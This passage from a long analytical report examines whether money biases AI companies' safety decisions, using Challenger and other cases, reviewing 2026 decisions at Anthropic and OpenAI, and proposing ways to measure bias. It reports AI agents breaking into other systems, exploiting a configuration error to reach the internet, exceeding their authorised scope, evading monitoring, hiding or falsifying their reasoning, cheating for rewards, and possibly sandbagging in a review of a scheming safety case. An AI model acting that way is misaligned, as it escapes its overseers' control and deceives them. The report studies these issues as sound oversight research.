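The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this as the main explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She traced the decision back to November 1981, when hot gas damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for such damage, but engineers studied it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they did the same. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, damage that would once have stopped the programme had become an expected result, and people who followed NASA's procedures could approve the launch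 without believing they were gambling with lives.

Some of the facts are hard to explain as a calculation of profit. NASA often postponed launches, and another day's delay would have cost Thiokol little compared with a disaster. After the accident, the company gave up $10 million in fees under its contract. A manager who understood the danger and cared only about money should have advised NASA to wait.

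The engineers also failed to make the best argument for waiting. The commission later pointed out that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above. The discussion that evening focused on the flights with damage, one of which took place at 75°F, so the link with cold looked weak. The engineers wanted to stop the launch, so a wish to please NASA cannot explain why they left out the flights without damage.

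Vaughan's account still allows for the influence of money, since she gives schedules and budgets a large part in shaping what people at NASA regarded as normal. Accepting a little more damage let the next flight go ahead, while redesigning the joint could have grounded the fleet for many months. Each time, the cheaper choice also made further damage easier to accept. Financial pressure could have influenced the standard over those four years even if nobody thought about the contract on the last evening. We cannot tell how much it did, because there was no shuttle programme without those pressures to compare.

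### How far the evidence transfers to AI companies

AI companies resemble these industries most closely in how they make decisions. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives ordinarily decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Boeing at least needed the FAA's approval, even if the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff. Within a company, staff who work further from the business side may also make better judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams at one credit-rating agency, where the internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business.

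The standards are also vague, as they were for the O-rings. Gujarat's limit was a number, so an auditor who wanted to help a dirty factory had to report a false figure. An AI developer can often reach a convenient answer by interpreting "significantly" narrowly or choosing a demanding comparison group. The resulting bias would therefore probably look more like it did in drug trials and Challenger than in Gujarat. Making up test results wholesale seems less likely at a large AI company, where many colleagues see the data and some later leave for competitors.

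AI developers have at least as much money at stake. Boeing risked $150 million on Southwest's first order, which is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The bias may not be larger, though, because none of the five cases shows how bias grows with the sum involved.

The biggest differences concern what an outsider could learn from the decisions, as the table shows.

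| Setting | Decisions to compare | Check on the original judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Thousands of readings from 473 plants | Engineers measured the same pollutants again |
| Vesting and investment | 26,724 company quarters | None that shows whether a particular cut was wise |
| Drug and device trials | More than 8,000 trials | Other trials of the same product, where they exist |
| 737 MAX | One aircraft programme | Two crashes |
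| Challenger | 24 earlier shuttle flights | Inspection of the boosters recovered after flight |
| AI releases | A few major models per developer each year | No agreed measure for most capability thresholds |

Suppose judges with no financial stake would clear 50% of borderline models, while judges who own shares in the developer would clear 64%, a gap like the one in the drug trials. A researcher would need about 200 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. No developer makes nearly that many major release decisions, and the models differ so much that pooling decisions across companies would be difficult.

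Even a large number of decisions would not help much without a way to tell which were right. In Gujarat, an engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. No comparable check can show whether a model would "significantly help" a real attacker, because that depends on who the attacker is and what else they can use. A second laboratory test may repeat the first one's mistakes.

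A good safety record is weaker evidence of sound safety judgements than it seems. If each shuttle flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. AI developers have released models for several years without a catastrophe, but this would often happen even if their judgements were somewhat too optimistic.

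Outsiders can check parts of an AI safety assessment much as the engineers checked the auditors. With access to the same model, they can rerun a hacking test and compare the success rate with the published one. The Gujarat evidence applies fairly directly to such reported scores. It applies much less to the later decision about whether a score indicates danger. The drug trials suggest that a financial interest could have more influence on that decision, and repeating the test would not reveal it.

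## Have AI companies' safety decisions followed their financial interests?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI company judged a borderline test result fairly, but they can check whether its public decisions matched its financial interests at the time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each made some safety decisions that were in their financial interest and others that cost them money. The table lists the main ones by date.

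| Decision | Money at stake at the time | Direction | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 24 February | Future sales and funding that a pause would have threatened | With the money | Unclear thresholds, safeguards that no single company can build, competition |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February and March | A $200 million contract, and possibly billions in other sales | Against the money | Conviction, reputation |
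| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, August | Delays to new models and, for Anthropic, a coming stock market listing | Against the money in the short term | Fear of another public break-in |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Sales of its flagship model | With the money | A sincere belief that the safeguards were good enough |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Idle chips and later releases | Against the money in the short term | Fear of another public break-in |
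| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Sales in the autumn | Against the money in the short term | An unreliable model would also have been a poor product |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, reported 1 October | Secret designs that could give it a lead | Disputed | A breach of confidentiality rules, according to OpenAI |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quotes TIME, Dario Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously.

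Dropping its safety pledge suited Anthropic's finances. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) notes that the company had just secured $30 billion in new funding and was doing well with its programming tool Claude Code. The pledge could one day have forced Anthropic to stop training while its competitors carried on, which would have alarmed new investors. However, Anthropic says this situation had "not yet arisen", so the pledge does not seem to have been delaying a model. Dropping it saved the company a possible future cost that nobody can estimate precisely.

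Anthropic gives several reasons of its own. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.

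A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against model theft as "currently not possible". This is the most persuasive part of the explanation, because RAND has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. But under the old pledge, a company that could not build an adequate safeguard was supposed to stop. Anthropic's argument shows that the pledge might have become very expensive to keep, and a critic who suspected financial bias would say the same.

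Anthropic's other main argument is that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company had always reserved the right to weaken key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the rewrite did not break any rules. But the blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

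Anthropic's policy probably had to change, but money may have influenced how the company changed it, since it could have kept a duty to pause and asked outsiders to approve exceptions. Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and relies largely on published goals and reports to protect that work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

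That same month, Anthropic put a $200 million agreement to supply the Pentagon at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Amodei refused to lift restrictions on the military's use of Claude because he was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 3 March the Pentagon decided to bar Anthropic from its supply chain, using a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

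Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself. Even if all $200 million had fallen in a single year, it would have been only about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. But The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a court filing in which Krishna Rao estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Rao had a reason to stress the damage, because Anthropic was asking a court to stop it. If the company did lose billions, other customers more than made up for them, because its revenue still grew very fast in 2026.

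When Anthropic first refused the terms, it may have expected to lose only the contract. But once its executives knew about the larger risk, they went to court rather than accept. This is good evidence that they will give up a substantial sum for something they believe in, or at least to protect their reputation as people who would.

The courts have so far reached different conclusions under two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case applies only if the supplier had a bad motive, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that the other law has no such requirement. The government had shown that Claude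 refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might also refuse during a real operation.

ETV Bharat (2026) reports in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

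Anthropic's two decisions that February make sense if money influences it mainly when the evidence is unclear, but not if it always does whatever pays best. The Pentagon dispute was about whether to permit particular uses, which didn't require interpreting an ambiguous test, while the pledge to pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic itself found hard to apply. But Anthropic could also have been honest both times, so the decisions don't show that it was biased.

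### The training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

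Anthropic also found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks and had halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

Neither company has published the cost of its pauses. Suppose OpenAI had set aside chips costing $50 million a day for the work it stopped in September. If they all sat idle for 11 days, the company would have wasted $550 million. The actual cost could be much lower if it used some of the chips for other work. Both companies also kept trying to advance. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that both were said to be working on new and more powerful models.

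The pauses may also have protected the companies' money. Later in September, Anthropic's draft prospectus was circulating among investors, and the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. If a pause lowered that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion on paper. But another break-in shortly before the listing could easily have cost them more, so an executive who cared only about the share price might also have paused the riskiest training.

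The listing went ahead in November and brought Anthropic about $79.4 billion, according to the Hindustan Times. The pauses are therefore evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay of a few weeks before a very large sale of shares. They are weak evidence of what it would have done if fixing the problem had required postponing the listing.

### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and holding it back was probably the company's most expensive decision of the autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 18 November OpenAI cited the model as an example of its new practice of holding back releases when it needs more time. It also said it now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

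If the new model would have added 10% to OpenAI's March revenue of about $2 billion a month, holding it back for three months would have cost about $600 million. The loss was probably larger by autumn, since the company had grown. OpenAI still needed to raise money, although Altman has signalled that it will not go ahead with its planned stock market listing while safety risks are mounting.

Holding the model back may still have been the better business decision, because companies that let an AI agent handle their email or code want it to do only what it has permission to do.

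The release of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September seems to have been a harder decision. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the model performs better than its predecessors but is also better at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what it is thinking or doing. OpenAI released it anyway, with restrictions on its most powerful hacking abilities. The company may have been right that the restrictions were enough. But if money did influence a decision about Astra, it was more likely this one than the decision to shelve a model that had clearly done badly in its tests.

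### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, around the end of September. It suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, the company's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

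The dispute began over monitoring AI models' reasoning. Many current models write it out before they answer, and researchers can read it to look for signs of deception. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. Some of those designs could make models more capable, so OpenAI might have given up a commercial lead by agreeing. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

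OpenAI says it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI had a real interest in secrecy, and some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings.

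The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was independently investigating the Hugging Face break-in and had hired Greenblatt to help. He says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he says. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported the mistake immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to reporters.

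Nothing published so far settles which account is right. OpenAI could support its version by showing that it had dismissed other employees who committed similar breaches but had not raised safety concerns. If it had tolerated such breaches by those employees, the researchers' version would be much more plausible.

Money could have played a part in the dismissals under either account. If the researchers did leak OpenAI's designs, the company was protecting valuable property by dismissing them, as most companies would. If they did not, it removed three people who wanted to restrict profitable research, though managers might also have acted out of irritation or a mistaken suspicion. Other companies also guard their designs. Anthropic, for example, excluded information about its models' architecture when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'.

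The dismissals could affect later safety decisions even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. The three warned in an October letter that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI has since said it ran a pilot in which METR's researchers worked inside the company. This is some evidence against that fear, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

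### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and some say the companies should stop training new models altogether. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models told Axios they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

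One technical concern in the sources is that safety tests are becoming less reliable. More capable models are better at cheating to earn training rewards, and some have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, executives will have to rely more on judgement just as the financial stakes are rising.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed out that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

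The employees were mostly predicting what executives would do, and the article does not identify a dangerous model that executives released for money. It also contains some evidence against the charge, because both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. They lose sales by holding these models back, but the financial loss is smaller than it looks because they can still use the models for their own research. Some employees want future models kept for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

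Anthropic's employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company had listed its shares five days before the Axios article appeared, and most staff could not yet sell the bulk of theirs. On the morning of the article, the shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Something else may have caused the fall, but employees who spoke to a reporter despite this incentive were probably sincere. That doesn't make them right, and employees who distrust their managers may have been more willing to talk to Axios than contented ones.

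### Competition

A company can take risks because it fears its competitors, even if nobody there is thinking about their own shares. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from July 2026, describes a mathematical model of this by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. Each company in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. Being the first to build artificial general intelligence is extremely valuable, but unsafe development could cause a catastrophe. As more companies join, each one devotes a larger proportion of its resources to speed, and the chance of harm rises.

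The model also suggests that companies may keep racing when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. Suppose four companies are racing and a fifth is deciding whether to join. The prize is worth 100 points to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company 300 points, including any that stayed out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with four companies and 11% with five. If there is no catastrophe, each racer is equally likely to win. These numbers are invented, but they show the logic. The fifth company's expected results are:

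Stay out: −0.10 × 300 = −30

Join: 0.89 × 1/5 × 100 − 0.11 × 300 = −15.2

A company joins the race because staying out would be even worse for it. All five companies would be better off if nobody raced, so they might all sincerely support a rule that slowed everyone down. This could explain why Amodei and Altman called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 while their companies continued to build stronger models.

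The model gives some support to Kaplan's point about competitors, but it also gives a reason to keep the pledge. In the model, if one company convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too. Anthropic's pledge was probably not convincing enough to have this effect, because the company could rewrite it at any time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, but there is no clear evidence that they slowed down.

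Competition is therefore a serious alternative explanation to personal greed, though not to financial interest in general, since much of the value of winning is money. It would be better to compare executives who face the same competitors but have different personal stakes. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's restructuring, while Amodei owns a large stake in Anthropic. If personal shareholdings were the main influence, one might expect Anthropic to be much less willing to pause than OpenAI, but the companies' decisions in 2026 show no such difference. However, many of Altman's colleagues do own equity, and two companies are far too few for a proper test.

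### Sincere disagreement about risk

Executives may release models that their own researchers fear simply because they judge the danger to be smaller than the researchers do. Even the employees who spoke to Axios disagreed about whether the problems of control could be fixed. When well-informed people disagree this much, some of them will think any decision is reckless or too cautious.

Money alone cannot explain why executives and worried researchers disagree about safety, because many of those researchers also own shares. But executives usually have far more money at stake.

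There is some evidence that executives are more worried than their decisions suggest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers tone this down in public but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with him. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of development. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause.

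If Coxon is right, many executives go ahead because they think the benefits justify the danger, or because they expect someone worse to build the same thing, rather than because they think the danger is negligible. These beliefs can be honest, but they are also very convenient for someone who owns a large part of the company.

### Reputation and fear of regulation

Companies may also pause because they fear bad publicity or new laws. OpenAI announced its August pause about a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public, which fits this explanation. The September pause fits it less well, since the incident happened in OpenAI's own systems and the company reported it. But journalists and politicians were already watching closely, and the incident would have looked much worse if it had leaked later.

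Reputation could explain some of the warnings too. According to Fortune (2026), sceptics see talk of catastrophe as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, although Coxon said his own warning was not a "marketing stunt". Legal liability is a more ordinary explanation for the 80 pages about risk in Anthropic's 261-page draft prospectus. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of its prospectus, so listing dangers frankly protects the company financially.

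Public promises are weaker evidence than costly actions. When Anthropic went public, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its models were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Employees and the public can hold him to that promise, but he gave up little by making it, and Anthropic had already abandoned an important promise that February.

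Fear of regulation is harder to assess because politicians wanted opposite things. In September Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Democrats in Congress called for more oversight after the Axios report. But President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" (The New Voice of Ukraine, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, 2026), and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions. A company that cared only about pleasing the federal government would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms and said less about slowing down.

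### Clear cases and close calls

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms are good evidence that financial interests do not always determine companies' decisions, but much weaker evidence that they have no influence. Suppose every new model receives a danger score from 0 to 100. A disinterested judge would hold back any model that scores 50 or more, while a judge who owns shares in the developer would hold back only those that score 60 or more. If 100 models have scores spread evenly across the scale, the disinterested judge holds back 50 and the shareholder still holds back 40.

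The shareholder released ten models that a disinterested judge would have stopped, all with scores between 50 and 60. An observer who studied only those 40 costly decisions might conclude that money did not influence the shareholder. A model that breaks into another company's computers, or fails its safety tests badly, would score far higher than 60, and both judges would stop it.

The same example shows why a profitable decision does not prove bias. The shareholder released 60 models, all of which made money, but a disinterested judge would also have released 50 of them. AI companies earn money by releasing models, so nearly every release serves their financial interests, including releases of safe models.

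The most useful evidence would come from borderline decisions, but few are public. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold under its old policy, it took the cautious view and applied the stricter safeguards. In May 2025, for instance, it introduced stronger protections, chiefly against misuse involving chemical and biological weapons. This is better evidence against bias than a pause after a public break-in, because Anthropic could have argued that the safeguards were not yet needed. However, the company also says that these protections came at a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before it faced a similar case in which caution would have been far more expensive.

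Many smaller decisions never become public. OpenAI announced that it had stopped training for 11 days, but companies rarely announce that a team repeated a failed test or chose a more favourable comparison group. Outsiders trying to tell whether money influenced a company's judgement therefore see mainly the large decisions, where the evidence of danger was often too strong to ignore.

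## How can the effect of an incentive on safety decisions be measured?

The effect of an incentive is the difference between what someone decided and what the same person would have decided without it. If a safety lead owns 10,000 shares, nobody can observe how that person would have judged the same test results without them. A researcher therefore has to find a substitute for the missing decision, such as one made by another person, one made at another time, or the one that a rule written in advance would give. Outsiders can apply some methods to public documents, but the more reliable methods need records that only the companies hold.

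### Mapping who gains from what

A researcher can start by listing the incentives. For each share award or contract, she records who receives the money, what event triggers the payment, how large it is compared with the person's wealth or the company's cash, and how soon it could arrive. She also records how much discretion someone has in deciding whether the event has happened, because that discretion can matter more than the amount. For example, a $50,000 bonus for a tester whose report decides whether a launch goes ahead could distort a safety test more than a $5 billion payment tied to audited revenue.

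The table applies these questions to the milestone that could have forced Amazon to pay OpenAI the last $35 billion of its investment. Its sources are the letter Amazon filed in February 2026 and a passage from Amazon's next quarterly report, as quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

| Question | What the public documents show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
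| Who receives the money? | OpenAI | Whether any executive's pay depended on it |
| On what event? | OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" | What the milestones were |
| How much? | $35 billion, or about a year and a half of revenue at OpenAI's rate in March 2026 | How much cash OpenAI had |
| How soon? | Five business days after OpenAI gave notice; the commitment would have expired at the end of 2028 | How close OpenAI was to the milestones |
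| How much discretion? | OpenAI had to give the notice | Whether the test was a count, an expert's finding or OpenAI's own opinion |

The sum, just under $35 billion, is public, but the definition of the milestone is not, and that definition could change the assessment. If the milestone was the launch of a product on Amazon's cloud by a certain date, anyone could have checked whether it was met, and it would have had little to do with how OpenAI judged its models' abilities. If OpenAI's own researchers had to conclude that a model could do most valuable work, the payment would have depended on a judgement that money can bias.

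Press reports do not settle which it was. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese article by 张 that relays the Financial Times, describes the condition as a major technological breakthrough in AI. But PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon said in February the money would follow within months, "when certain conditions are met". Amazon may have expected OpenAI to list its shares that soon, or the milestone may have been more modest than the reports suggest.

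Under one of the smaller terms, OpenAI's only penalty for giving notice late was that Amazon's deadline moved back by the same number of days. OpenAI therefore had little reason to rush a doubtful finding, unless it needed the cash quickly.

A map of this kind shows where to look for bias, but not whether there is any. In March 2026 a researcher would probably have chosen the Amazon milestone as one of the first incentives to examine. Amazon then paid in full even though OpenAI had not met the milestone, and did not explain why. The map is also more likely to include incentives that securities law makes public. It would omit a manager's private promise of promotion after a successful launch, though that promise might influence a tester more than any contract.

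### Giving the same evidence to different judges

Suppose a researcher removes the developer's conclusion from a file on a model's biological weapons test, then gives the file to 20 employees who own shares in the developer and 20 outsiders who own none. Each reader estimates the chance that the model is over the threshold. The employees' estimates average 30%, and the outsiders' average 45%.

The employees' shares might explain the gap, but the employees also know the model better, and people who volunteer to review AI risks may be unusually worried about them. A fairer test would recruit only outsiders and randomly assign who pays them, so that the developer pays half of them and an independent fund pays the rest. The accounting experiment that asked auditors to imagine different clients used a similar design. The test with outsiders would measure the effect of a fee, though, and a founder's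 shares might have a very different effect.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises a concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. In its experiment, two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The two copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged which copy's answer to each question was better.

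As judges, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. This difference does not show which judge was biased. GPT-4o may have been fair while Claude favoured the copy trained on Claude's answers, or that copy may really have been better and GPT-4o underrated it. Bansal and Maini calculate a separate "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures are based on the same difference of 93 votes, so they cannot be used to separate one judge's bias from the other's.

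Neither judge had money at stake. Employees and outsiders could disagree for similar reasons, because people who have spent a year reading a model's answers may come to find them normal.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outsiders of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concerned scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals). The reviewers worked with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They included specialists in safety engineering, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

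DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act undetected as well as the most skilled humans can. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

The reviewers found gaps in nearly every part of the argument. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind had said that the case covered "internal deployment" but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

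The most important gap was in the argument that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to sabotage a company. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing this, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this argument. In response, they cited two accidents in which one faulty change did great damage. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

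The CrowdStrike example is good because it shows that access to the right system can matter more than stealth. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also answer that both were accidents, and that oversight might catch deliberate sabotage more often. Still, the reviewers showed that a central premise needed much more evidence than DeepMind had given.

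None of this shows that money caused the gaps. The reviewers attribute them to the current state of the field and call DeepMind's case unusually explicit for a public justification for releasing a model. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument and published its tests, which a company trying to hide problems would be less likely to do. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

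Their method could not have revealed a financial bias. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, to counter the authors' tendency to look for confirmation. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it mostly finds those that made the model look too safe. A researcher looking for bias would also need to count the mistakes that made it look too dangerous. If 15 mistakes made the model look too safe and 14 made it look too dangerous, that would suggest carelessness rather than bias.

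She would also need a comparison. Academics with no stake in Google could write their own safety case from the same test results, in the same amount of time. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each case could then count the errors that favoured DeepMind and the errors that went against it. If DeepMind's case had many more errors in DeepMind's favour than the academics' case did, money would be a more plausible explanation, although loyalty to colleagues could also explain the difference.

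This would be slow. The original review took one person about four months of full-time work, so ten reviews on that scale would take more than three years of labour. One of the team's recommendations would take much less work. They recommend that reviewers record their own view of the remaining risk before reading the developer's view or discussing the risk with one another. If developers' staff did the same, a company would build up pairs of independent judgements that researchers could compare later.

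### Suspicious dates and scores

Timing can also help reveal bias. If money influences safety judgements, findings that a model is below a threshold should be more common shortly before shares vest or a funding tranche is due. The study of American chief executives worked because boards had mostly set the vesting dates years earlier. A similar study of AI developers would need financial dates that were also set well in advance, and the date of every threshold finding, including the unfavourable ones.

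Listing dates are less useful because the company chooses them. A company may list its shares soon after a favourable safety test because investors like the new model, so the timing would look suspicious even if the test was fair.

Using too many dates is also a problem. Suppose a company's staff can sell shares in four periods a year, and the company also has one large vesting date and one tranche deadline. A researcher counts any favourable finding in the 30 days before any of these six events. If the 30-day windows do not overlap, they cover 180 days of the year, so about 49% of findings would fall within them by chance. She should therefore choose the events and the length of the window before looking at the findings.

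Scores just below a threshold can also be suspicious, as the pollution readings in Gujarat were. To look for this in AI, a researcher needs many scores and a numerical limit. Outsiders usually have neither, partly because a threshold such as "significantly help" has no number. Even with a number, an independent team would have to rerun the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, to rule out the possibility that the developer honestly added safeguards until its model just passed. The researcher also needs to record which version of the threshold applied, because a developer can change the threshold instead of the scores.

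The small number of decisions is harder to overcome. Suppose honest assessors would pass 80% of the models they examine, and a company has passed ten models in a row. The chance of this without any bias is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

An honest company would therefore produce ten straight passes about 11% of the time. Among five honest companies, the chance that at least one would do so is 43%, and a journalist might well write about that one.

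The result depends heavily on how many models deserve to pass, as the table shows.

| Share of models that honest assessors would pass | Chance of ten passes in a row | Passes in a row needed before the chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 95% | 60% | 59 |

Nobody knows which row applies to any AI company. If most models really are below the threshold, an outsider could wait many years for a run long enough to be informative.

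Ten passes are still some evidence of bias. Suppose that biased assessors would pass 95% of models like these, and honest assessors 80%. Biased assessors would then pass all ten 60% of the time, which is more than five times as often as honest assessors would. Someone who initially thought bias was 20% likely should raise that estimate to about 58%.

But this assumes that the public hears about every decision. If a company announces its passes and quietly reworks the models that fail, its public record will show only passes, however honest its assessors are.

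### A checklist from medicine

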